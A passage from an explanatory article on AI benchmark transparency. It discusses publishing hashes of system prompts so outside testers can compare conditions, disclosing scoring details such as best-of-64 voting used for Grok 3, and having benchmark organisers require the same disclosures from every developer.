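Companies may also want to protect trade secrets, such as the instructions and scaffolds that get the best results from their models. Türkoğlu says they should name what they withhold, so that readers know which part of a comparison they can't check. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest publishing a hash of the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a task. A hash is a short code computed from the text. Two testers with the same hash almost certainly used the same prompt, and nobody can read the prompt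 from the hash. Outsiders still can't repeat the test, but they can check whether two scores share this important condition.

Most details of a metric give away even less. A competitor would probably gain little from knowing that a company counts unreadable answers as wrong. Developers more likely stay silent because disclosure can make a score look worse. Türkoğlu accepts that a claim openly marked as untested looks weaker than the same claim without the label, and a score labelled "best of 64 attempts" likewise looks weaker than an unlabelled one. xAI disclosed its 64-attempt vote for Grok 3, and critics used that information against its chart. A developer that discloses more than its rivals takes this risk alone, which is an argument for benchmark organisers to require the same details from everyone who submits a score.
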